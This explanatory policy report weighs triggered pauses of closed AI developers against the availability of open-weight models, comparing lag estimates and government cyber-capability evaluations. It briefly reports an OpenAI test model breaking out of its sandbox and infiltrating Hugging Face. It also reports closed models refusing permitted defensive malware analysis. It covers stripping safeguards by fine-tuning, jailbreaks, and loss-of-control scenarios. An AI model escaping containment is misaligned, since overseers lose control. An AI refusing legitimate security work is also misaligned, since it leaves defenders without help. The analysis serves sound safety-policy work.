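# Pausing closed AI developers when comparable open-weight models are already public

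## The decision and why published weights change it

A modern AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. The developer of a closed model, such as Claude from the American company Anthropic, keeps the weights private and lets outsiders use the model only through its own service or licensed hosts. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, are called open-weight. People often call them "open source" too, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that most developers who release weights hold back the training code and data.

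In 2026, company heads, researchers and legislators proposed several ways to restrain the most capable models. One is a triggered pause, which requires several developers to halt or slow down once one of them turns out to have crossed a capability threshold. The threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, that calls for extra measures.

Suppose a closed developer reports that its newest model has crossed the threshold, and the government is considering a pause for its rivals. An open-weight model of similar ability is already public, with copies on thousands of private machines. The pause would stop the companies but wouldn't prevent anyone from running those copies. The official who has to sign the pause or advise against it needs to know what it would still achieve.

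### Thresholds, and why a pause would bind rivals

Companies wrote most of today's thresholds for themselves. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes their safety policies as nested if-then commitments, in which a developer must apply safeguards it named in advance if tests show that a model has passed a stated level in some area of risk. Safeguards are measures against misuse, such as trained refusals, usage monitoring and account blocking. A company might limit access to verified users at a lower threshold and withhold the model from the public at a high one. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public over cybersecurity concerns.

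Some developers' policies include a commitment to pause. Under Meta's policy, the company must stop development if a model reaches the policy's critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that commitment half marks. One criticism was that Meta had set no conditions for withdrawing a model already in use, probably because it releases its models openly.

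A promise like Meta's stops only one company. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a developer that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. In the economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research. The model compares these choices with the single share that would be best for the labs jointly if they all adopted it. When one lab adopts that share alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the risk reduction. Removing the contest to arrive first closes over ninety percent of the modelled gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and coordination.

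*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance their capabilities, while safety advances at a fixed, slower rate. Equally capable firms both pause as long as their capabilities are not too far above what safety can handle, and race beyond that point. If that is right, a joint pause has to come early, before the gap between capabilities and safety grows too large.

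These results are about mathematical models, and the two-firm game makes an important assumption that a firm's capability is the sum of its own past speeds. Published weights break this assumption because anyone can acquire the capability by downloading them.

### Three things a pause can stop

A pause can apply to training, to a developer's internal use of a model, or to release. Anthropic has recently adopted limited versions of all three voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. He said it would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists paused model launches among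 the company's other voluntary steps.

A pause on release keeps a finished model from the public. It prevents much less misuse once people can download a model of similar ability, because anyone the closed service refuses can use the published model instead. The pause still withholds any capabilities the closed model has beyond the published one. It also keeps other developers from training their own weaker models on the closed model's outputs, which is called distillation.

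A pause on internal use stops a developer from using its own new model, especially to build the next one. Copies of published models on private machines do little to undermine the pause while they remain weaker, and few of their owners have a frontier company's computing power. But a company barred from using its own model for research could get around the pause by downloading a published one of similar ability, unless the rule covers the activity regardless of which model is used.

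Published weights weaken a pause on training the least, because nobody can download a model that hasn't been trained. But they give developers outside the pause a strong base for fine-tuning (further training), usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Those developers can also keep training new models from scratch. A training pause therefore delays the most capable systems, and the length of the delay depends on how close the other developers are to building them.

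### What is in force and what is only proposed

As of early December 2026, no triggered pause appears to be in force anywhere. Anthropic's steps bind only Anthropic, and no threshold or incident triggered its training delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the delay is meant to make the weights more secure and improve alignment, meaning how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers intend.

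Existing laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 are all transparency laws, and Zhang notes that the European Union's AI Act requires documentation and transparency. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary.

Stronger powers exist only as proposals. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory outside testing for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up those dangers, with a government power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. In July, House members introduced a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A Senate draft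 followed in September that would put a duty of care on AI firms, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

By November Amodei wanted the blocking power to extend to internal training and deployment. He also wanted a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly stronger model could help improve its successors. Lifland (2026) quotes both proposals in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and backs the blocking power despite what he calls "many huge problems" with it. He argues that companies cannot judge their own risks in the public interest.

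Powers like these apply to one company's model at a time. They would become a triggered pause only if an official repeated the order for each rival, or if the law made one finding apply to every company. An order to shut down a model also works only if the company is able to shut it down, which it can't do once the weights are published.

None of this looks close to passing. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described American legislation as largely stalled at the end of November, but said that could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Major developers had backed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September, but *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) found that policymakers around the world still had no consensus. There is also no agreed design to vote on. In *Putting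 Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try some form of slowdown soon, but complains that "no one knows what that means".

### Why nobody can take published weights back

After launch, a closed developer can still watch how people use its model, update the filters, cut off an account or shut down the whole service. A developer loses all of these controls as soon as it publishes the model's weights.

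The most obvious reason is that people can keep and share copies. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real barrier to casual malicious users. But a determined person can still find the files on another host or get them from somebody who saved them. The model then runs on that person's own computer or cloud account, where the original developer cannot see how it is used. The developer also cannot repair those copies. It can only publish a new version and hope that people switch, whereas a closed developer can fix a flaw for every user.

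Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a user who runs the model privately can leave them out. Others are refusals that the model learned in training. These are stored in the weights, so a user can remove them by fine-tuning the model on examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. An open model can also help an attacker look for weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to study from outside.

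Developers can partly protect open-weight models against malicious fine-tuning. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering harmful material out of the training data can prevent it ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though filtering may also remove useful abilities. OpenAI adopted some protective techniques for its open-weight gpt-oss models and reported that versions it had fine-tuned for harm did not reach its high capability thresholds. But researchers have shown that retraining can disable safeguards, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how well these defences work against real attackers. Developers also have to build the defences in before publication, so they can't protect a model that is already public.

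Most people who download a model will never try any of this because they lack the skill or the motive, so the concern is the few who have both.

### What open weights are good for

In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first turned to commercial American models to investigate the attack, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions. The company then used a Chinese open-weight model.

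Open-weight models have practical advantages for ordinary users. A hospital or law firm can run one on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone else. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but published weights let people without that money adapt one to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. Price is another reason to use them, since American closed models are relatively expensive. By Mozilla's count, seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight.

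Open weights give researchers access that closed developers limit. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to people who study defensive security, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Open weights also put competitive pressure on a small group of firms. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questions whether a few companies should hold the most powerful systems.

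It is less clear whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Zhang argues that an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender must guard every route, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. The Hugging Face investigation suggests the opposite, but it is a single case. The gains in privacy, cost and research do not depend on the answer, and a rule that stopped open-weight releases along with closed ones would put those gains at risk.

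### Misuse and loss of control

Stoica also argues against restrictions. He says that once capable models are free to download, holding back American developers is unlikely to keep malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable abilities.

This argument is strong for misuse, where a person uses a model to do harm. The risk there depends on the most capable model that a malicious person can get with its safeguards off. If a published model has reached the threshold, that person needs closed models only for capabilities the published one lacks.

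The argument is much weaker when the risk is loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system that is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and has been deployed where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about the odds. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others doubt that systems will ever have the necessary abilities or expect monitoring to catch the problem. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems were not yet capable enough. OpenAI's model broke out of its test a few months later. The episode falls well short of their definition, but it began during the developer's own testing, so a pause on release would not have prevented it.

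In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) attributes misuse and loss of control to different causes. He says misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them, while loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. He rejects a full stop to development as infeasible and undesirable, but still wants a slower pace.

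Loss of control is mainly a danger of the most capable systems, so a pause on training or internal use can still reduce it while weaker models circulate freely. This holds only while the published models are weaker. A published model capable enough to escape control would be the worst case, because nobody could switch off every copy.

An official therefore has to settle several questions, roughly in this order. How long does an open-weight model take to match a closed model's level of ability (the lag)? Has any published model reached the threshold after proper elicitation, in which testers try to bring out the most a model can do? How much risk does a release or action add to that from models and other tools already available (the marginal risk)? How much time would a pause on closed developers gain? Should the rule cover new open-weight releases, and what can it do about published copies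 and their fine-tuned versions? Can it apply to developers in other countries? Which defences should be ready by the time the pause ends?

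## Measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Published estimates of the lag range from about two to ten months, and nearly all come from the same calculation. A tester chooses a capability, scores open-weight and closed models on the same tests, finds the earliest closed model that the best open-weight model matches, and subtracts the closed model's release date from the open-weight model's. The estimates differ because testers make different choices at each step, and an official who knows those choices can tell which estimate fits the decision.

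### A worked example

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyberattack skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* identifies GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, as the most capable open-weight model in this area at the time.

AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, and the eight hardest usually require someone with ten years in the field. Every model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels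 of difficulty. Both closed models came out in February, so the lag on these tasks was four months.

AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack without help. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, so the lag on this test is a little under seven months.

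These two results give AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months. Four months is the lag on short tasks and seven is the lag on long attacks, so the range is not a margin of error. AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it has far fewer cyber ranges than short tasks. It also cannot tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task.

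The lag can be counted either to the date an open-weight model catches up or to the present. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Progress Index, a common scale from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score. An open-weight developer therefore took 64 days to catch up with that score. By 3 December the lag counted to the present was 93 days, because the best open-weight model available still only matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag counted to the present drops when a strong open-weight model appears and then grows by a day every day until the next one.

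### Estimates of general ability

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index. Its next estimate, from May 2026, was four months, or 8 points, for the period since January.

The scores behind the May figure show how rough such estimates are. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November, which suggests a lag of around five months for Kimi K2.6. But Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 an uncertainty interval from 148.4 to 159.3, and the top of that interval is above the central score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later. This doesn't mean that the two models were level, because much of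 the uncertainty is probably common to all the models, since almost every interval stretches further up than down. Still, the estimates are uncertain enough that a change from three months to four is too small to prove that the gap is widening.

Index points are even harder to compare across editions. In October 2025, Epoch AI described 7 points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the May 2026 data, the two models are less than 3 points apart.

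Raschka's figures are similar, though they use a different index. Several leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by two to six months at release, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it was released in December 2026, so the leading Chinese model was far closer to the frontier than the leading American one.

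In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a much longer lag, about eight months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from China. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, weighting the five areas equally.

CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

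p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

Under this formula, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI scales ability so that every additional 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

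This approach can give a model a score even if it has not taken every test, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every domain. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits that assumption badly. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks but trailed it by 14 to 17 percentage points on the cybersecurity test, the abstract reasoning test and one of the software tests.

CAISI's figure also compares countries, since its chart sets the best publicly released American models against the best Chinese ones. In May 2026 that was close to comparing closed models with open-weight ones, because DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model CAISI had found, has open weights. That would change if a Chinese company kept its best model closed, or if an American company published the weights of a model near the frontier.

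### Five lags for one model

DeepSeek V4 Pro is useful for comparing methods because several groups have measured it. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, gives it the smallest lag on record. AISI tested it alongside GLM-5.2. CAISI also calculated the lag that DeepSeek's own published results would imply.

| Scores from | Tests | Nearest closed model | Lag |
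|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, as read by CAISI | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Five areas, with some non-public tests | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

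The weights are identical in every row, so the spread of about six months comes entirely from the tests and how people ran them. AISI's headline range slightly understates how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails closed models. On the simulated attack, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model of its time.

### Tests that developers can train towards

The largest disagreement in the table is between DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks and CAISI's. A developer can raise its score on a public test without making the model much more useful. The questions may end up in the training data, or the developer may keep adjusting the model until that score goes up. Both are harder when the questions are secret.

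CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. One was ARC-AGI-2, a restricted set of abstract puzzles, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 63 percent. The other was PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting software in a different programming language, on which they scored 44 and 60 percent. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, the two models were one point apart.

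A 2026 forum analysis found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time from when a closed model first passed each threshold to when an open-weight model did. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones.

Training towards the test is a likely cause, but some of the difference may come from the way people run private benchmarks. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. Some closed developers have also had some access to supposedly private tests, which could have made closed models look further ahead than they were. OpenAI, for example, had access to FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. These problems could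 make 8 to 10 months an overestimate. CAISI still estimated a lag of eight months after avoiding the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud machines with the developer's recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result to check for mistakes.

Another reason to trust tests where even the best models score well below 100 percent is that easier tests can hide a gap between models. All four models in CAISI's comparison scored between 90 and 100 percent on the mathematics benchmarks, so those benchmarks could not show much of a gap, even if one model is far better at harder problems.

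### Dangerous abilities and long tasks

A general index is only indirect evidence about a threshold for cyberattacks. Epoch AI has built a separate version of its index from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on this version in October with a score of 160. That is between the scores of GPT-5.4 (157 in March) and GPT-5.5 (162 in April), which gives the estimate that open-weight models trail by six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

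That is two or three months longer than Epoch AI's general estimate from May. Outside cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a longer gap, of about seven months, on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The gap can be wider still for the most dangerous capabilities. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure, but NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, found that the model never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts, while the most capable models averaged 20.

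A model's lag may depend on the length of the task as well as its subject. GLM-5.2 trailed by 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index and four months on AISI's short cyber tasks, so moving from general ability to cybersecurity made almost no difference to its lag. Moving from short tasks to a long attack added nearly three months. DeepSeek V4 Pro also fell further behind on the long attack. Evidence from two models and a handful of ranges is only suggestive, but it matches the complaint that open-weight developers do best on the neat, self-contained problems that make up most benchmarks.

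None of these estimates helps with biological weapons, the other common subject of thresholds. AISI states that its results support no inference about other capabilities. An official who needs to know how far open-weight models trail closed ones in biological capabilities has to commission an estimate.

### How hard the testers tried

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. If testers put more work into eliciting closed models than open ones, they will overestimate the lag. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' full capabilities, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. The token limit on short tasks does not seem to have mattered much. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

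AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but token prices vary widely between models. At the developers' advertised rates, one full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5, and may need only one success. Extra runs won't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time. But if its failures are partly due to chance, the lag is shorter for an attacker with a fixed budget than it is when models are compared at equal tokens.

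### Looking back and looking forward

All these figures give the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models can match. The effect of a pause depends instead on how long open-weight models will take to match today's closed models, which nobody can measure until they do.

The backward-looking gap can differ from the forward-looking one when progress is uneven. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 passed several of the same thresholds 4.3 months later, which made 4.3 months the backward-looking gap in January 2025. An observer in September 2024 would have had to forecast that gap, and the most recent backward-looking figures gave little sign that it would be so short. On the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek V3 was still 9.8 months behind in December 2024.

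In July, AISI wrote that its estimate of a 4-to-7-month gap could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent gains of two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those two had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever seen. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) later reported that the gap had "broadly held", with an open-weight model matching a closed one from June on three new ranges. The backward-looking estimate was a fair guide this time, but one case doesn't show that it will be reliable in general.

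Past trends offer little help because the estimates disagree about whether the gap is narrowing or widening. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity narrowed between 2025 and July 2026. The Artificial Analysis scores also suggest a narrowing since the end of 2024. But Epoch AI's general estimate rose by a month between October 2025 and May 2026, and the forum analysis found that the gap had been growing since DeepSeek-R1. AISI's trend is the most relevant to a cyber threshold because AISI used the same 70 tasks to compare models over time, although it has not published the 2025 results in detail.

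### Closed models that nobody outside has seen

Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Every estimate based on release dates has this weakness to some extent. Epoch AI's data lists OpenAI's o3 as published in December 2024 and released in April 2025. The lag of an open-weight model that matched o3 would be almost four months shorter if measured from release rather than publication.

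Testers also disagree about whether to count models that a company has announced but not released. Epoch AI's cyber index includes Mythos Preview, while CAISI's chart and Raschka's calculation cover only public releases. This matters for a triggered pause because the trigger might be a developer's finding about a model that is still private. The wait for an open-weight model to catch up would then start at that finding, so the official should add the months between the finding and the planned release to any lag based on public models. The developer may be the only one who knows how many months that is.

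Open-weight developers can have unreleased models too. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 but didn't release its weights until November, so for a few weeks the company had a model closer to the frontier than any that could be downloaded. The date the weights were released matters for misuse, while the date the company had the model matters for a race between developers.

### The same lag can mean a larger gap

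The danger comes from what the closed model can do that the open-weight one can't, though the lag is convenient to measure in months. When progress speeds up, each month of lag means a larger difference in capability.

Raschka's figures show this on a single scale. The best public closed model first reached 323 points on 9 June 2026 and 337 on 1 September, a rise of less than 14 points in 12 weeks. By 3 December it had reached 368, a rise of more than 31 points in about 13 weeks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 337, was therefore about three months behind in December, but the best public closed model had gained over twice as many points in those three months as in the previous 12 weeks. Epoch AI's index also showed unusually fast progress that autumn. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above what the earlier trend for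 reasoning models predicted.

A few months can also separate models that never succeed at a task from models that always do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. If a capability threshold lies at a step like that, the official can't tell from an average lag whether an open-weight model three months behind poses none of the danger that triggered the pause or will reach the same step with its next release.

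### Which figure to use

For a release pause meant to limit cyberattacks, AISI's estimate of four to seven months is the best starting point because it measures the dangerous ability directly, covers both short tasks and whole attacks, and compares release dates. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months supports the upper part of that range, though it counts back from October and so includes some time after GLM-5.3 came out. An official planning how much warning defenders will get should use four months, because overestimating the time is worse than underestimating it.

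A pause on training or internal use calls for a comparison between developers. CAISI's eight-month estimate suits this better if the developers outside the pause are mostly Chinese, because it covers five areas of ability and includes tests those developers could not train towards. But it dates from May 2026 and describes only released models, so the official should ask CAISI for a current figure and ask the closed developers what they have not released. General indices such as Epoch AI's and Raschka's are better for following the gap from month to month, because they are updated with each important release.

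Finding out whether a published model has already crossed the threshold requires testing it directly, because the lag only measures how far it trails closed models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release and was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models. Both judgements compare it with other models, so they don't establish whether it was capable enough to be dangerous.

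An opponent of a pause can cite DeepSeek's own benchmarks and say that open models are only two months behind, so stopping closed developers is pointless, while a supporter can cite private benchmarks and say that the lag is ten months, long enough for a pause to be useful. The official should check whether each argument still holds with the other side's number. If a release pause is worthwhile even with a two-month lag, the dispute over the figure doesn't matter much. If it is worthwhile only with a ten-month lag, the case is weak, because the private benchmarks probably overstate the gap and no direct cyber estimate from 2026 is that long.

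A lag estimate is nearly useless if it has no capability or date attached, or if it rests only on the developer's own scores. A trend is suspect when its points come from different methods. For example, comparing CAISI's May estimate of eight months with Raschka's December estimate of three would suggest that open-weight models had made up five months in half a year, but most of the difference could come from the tests. The most tempting mistake is to read the lag as the time a pause would gain. A four-month lag describes how quickly open-weight developers caught up while closed developers were still releasing new models, and a pause would change that.

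## Testing whether a published model has reached the threshold

A model crosses a capability threshold when it can do one particular dangerous thing, and an average lag doesn't show whether it can. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic work at a computer's command line, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 percent. The open-weight model has no lag on that test, but it failed all 12 attempts at Zero Energy, the AISI range that GPT-6 Astra solved in every completed run.

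A model can also be better at hacking than its general ability suggests. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which came out two months later.

A government institute such as AISI or CAISI will usually be responsible for testing the published model. It has to define the threshold in terms a test can measure, run the same tests on which the closed model reached the threshold, and try hard to elicit the published model's best performance. It also has to test the model without safeguards and account for capabilities that others could add by fine-tuning.

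### Stating the threshold in testable terms

Developers often define thresholds by the harm a model could help cause. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. Nobody can safely test that directly, so testers use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory work, and must judge what score would amount to meaningful help.

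Cyber thresholds are harder to test than they look. A threshold like "can attack a company network without human help" leaves open how well the network is protected, whether the attacker starts inside it, how much computing power the model may use and how often it has to succeed. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would each pass or fail depending on these conditions.

A threshold that requires a model to succeed in most attempts can miss models that are likely to succeed when an attacker tries repeatedly. If a model completes an attack in one attempt out of ten, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

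The finding also has to name the exact version of the closed model. In AISI's tests, a newer checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of Mythos Preview solved a range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved that range before. Both versions had the same name, so a rule that referred only to "Mythos Preview" would have left unclear which level of ability a published model had to match.

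Once the threshold is fixed, the published model should be given the same tests as the closed one, with the same tools and limits. If the closed model's developer based its finding on private tests, the rule should require it to share them with the institute. The institute can run the published model on its own machines, without revealing the questions to that model's developer.

### Testing without safeguards

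Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so testing it with them in place underestimates what an attacker could do. CAISI noted when it tested GLM-5.2 that this is true even if the model resists jailbreaks well. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around safeguards.

Testers need to switch off the closed model's safeguards too, because refusals hide its ability. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but couldn't finish the cyber test on Opus 4.7 because it refused so consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or biology tasks.

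That is useful evidence about how much help the public can get from each model, but it doesn't show which one is more capable. It is also limited as evidence about access, because closed models' safeguards can fail. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards of the American models in their tests of Kimi K3. Testers have had to do little to get around the safeguards of the open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any tasks.

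### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives the model a known software flaw and measures how far the model gets in writing an exploit, code that uses the flaw for an attack. All 41 flaws are in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Triggering a crash counts as partial progress, and the last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target and take it over.

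Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. The difference was clearest at the last stage, which the leading models reached on an average of 20 flaws and Kimi K3 reached on none. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tests a month earlier, had scored 24 percent overall.

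The other test was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The average Kimi K3 attempt got as far as step 17, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the leading American models 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. From that one success, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it access to the network.

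Whether Kimi K3 had reached "the cyber threshold" in July therefore depends on where the threshold is set. It had reached a threshold of completing at least one attack on a weakly defended network, but not one of writing complete exploits for a modern browser.

Another tester found a similar pattern. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks, recovered from failed approaches and was much more reliable than GLM-5.2. But in open-ended research into software flaws, it did not reach a confirmed security impact.

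The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation for the weakness. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly by distillation from Claude, the training data would contain few advanced exploits, because Anthropic's filters block requests for them. This is speculation, and even if it is right, open-weight developers have other ways to train models to write exploits. Three weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

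### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026

By December, AISI had harder ranges. It compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, a June 2026 model that AISI describes as that month's closed frontier, and found the two comparable on three new networks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for each network.

| Range | What the model faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
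|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine and other basic protections | 3 of 10 attempts completed; step 20 of 23 on average | 2 of 10 completed; step 19 on average |
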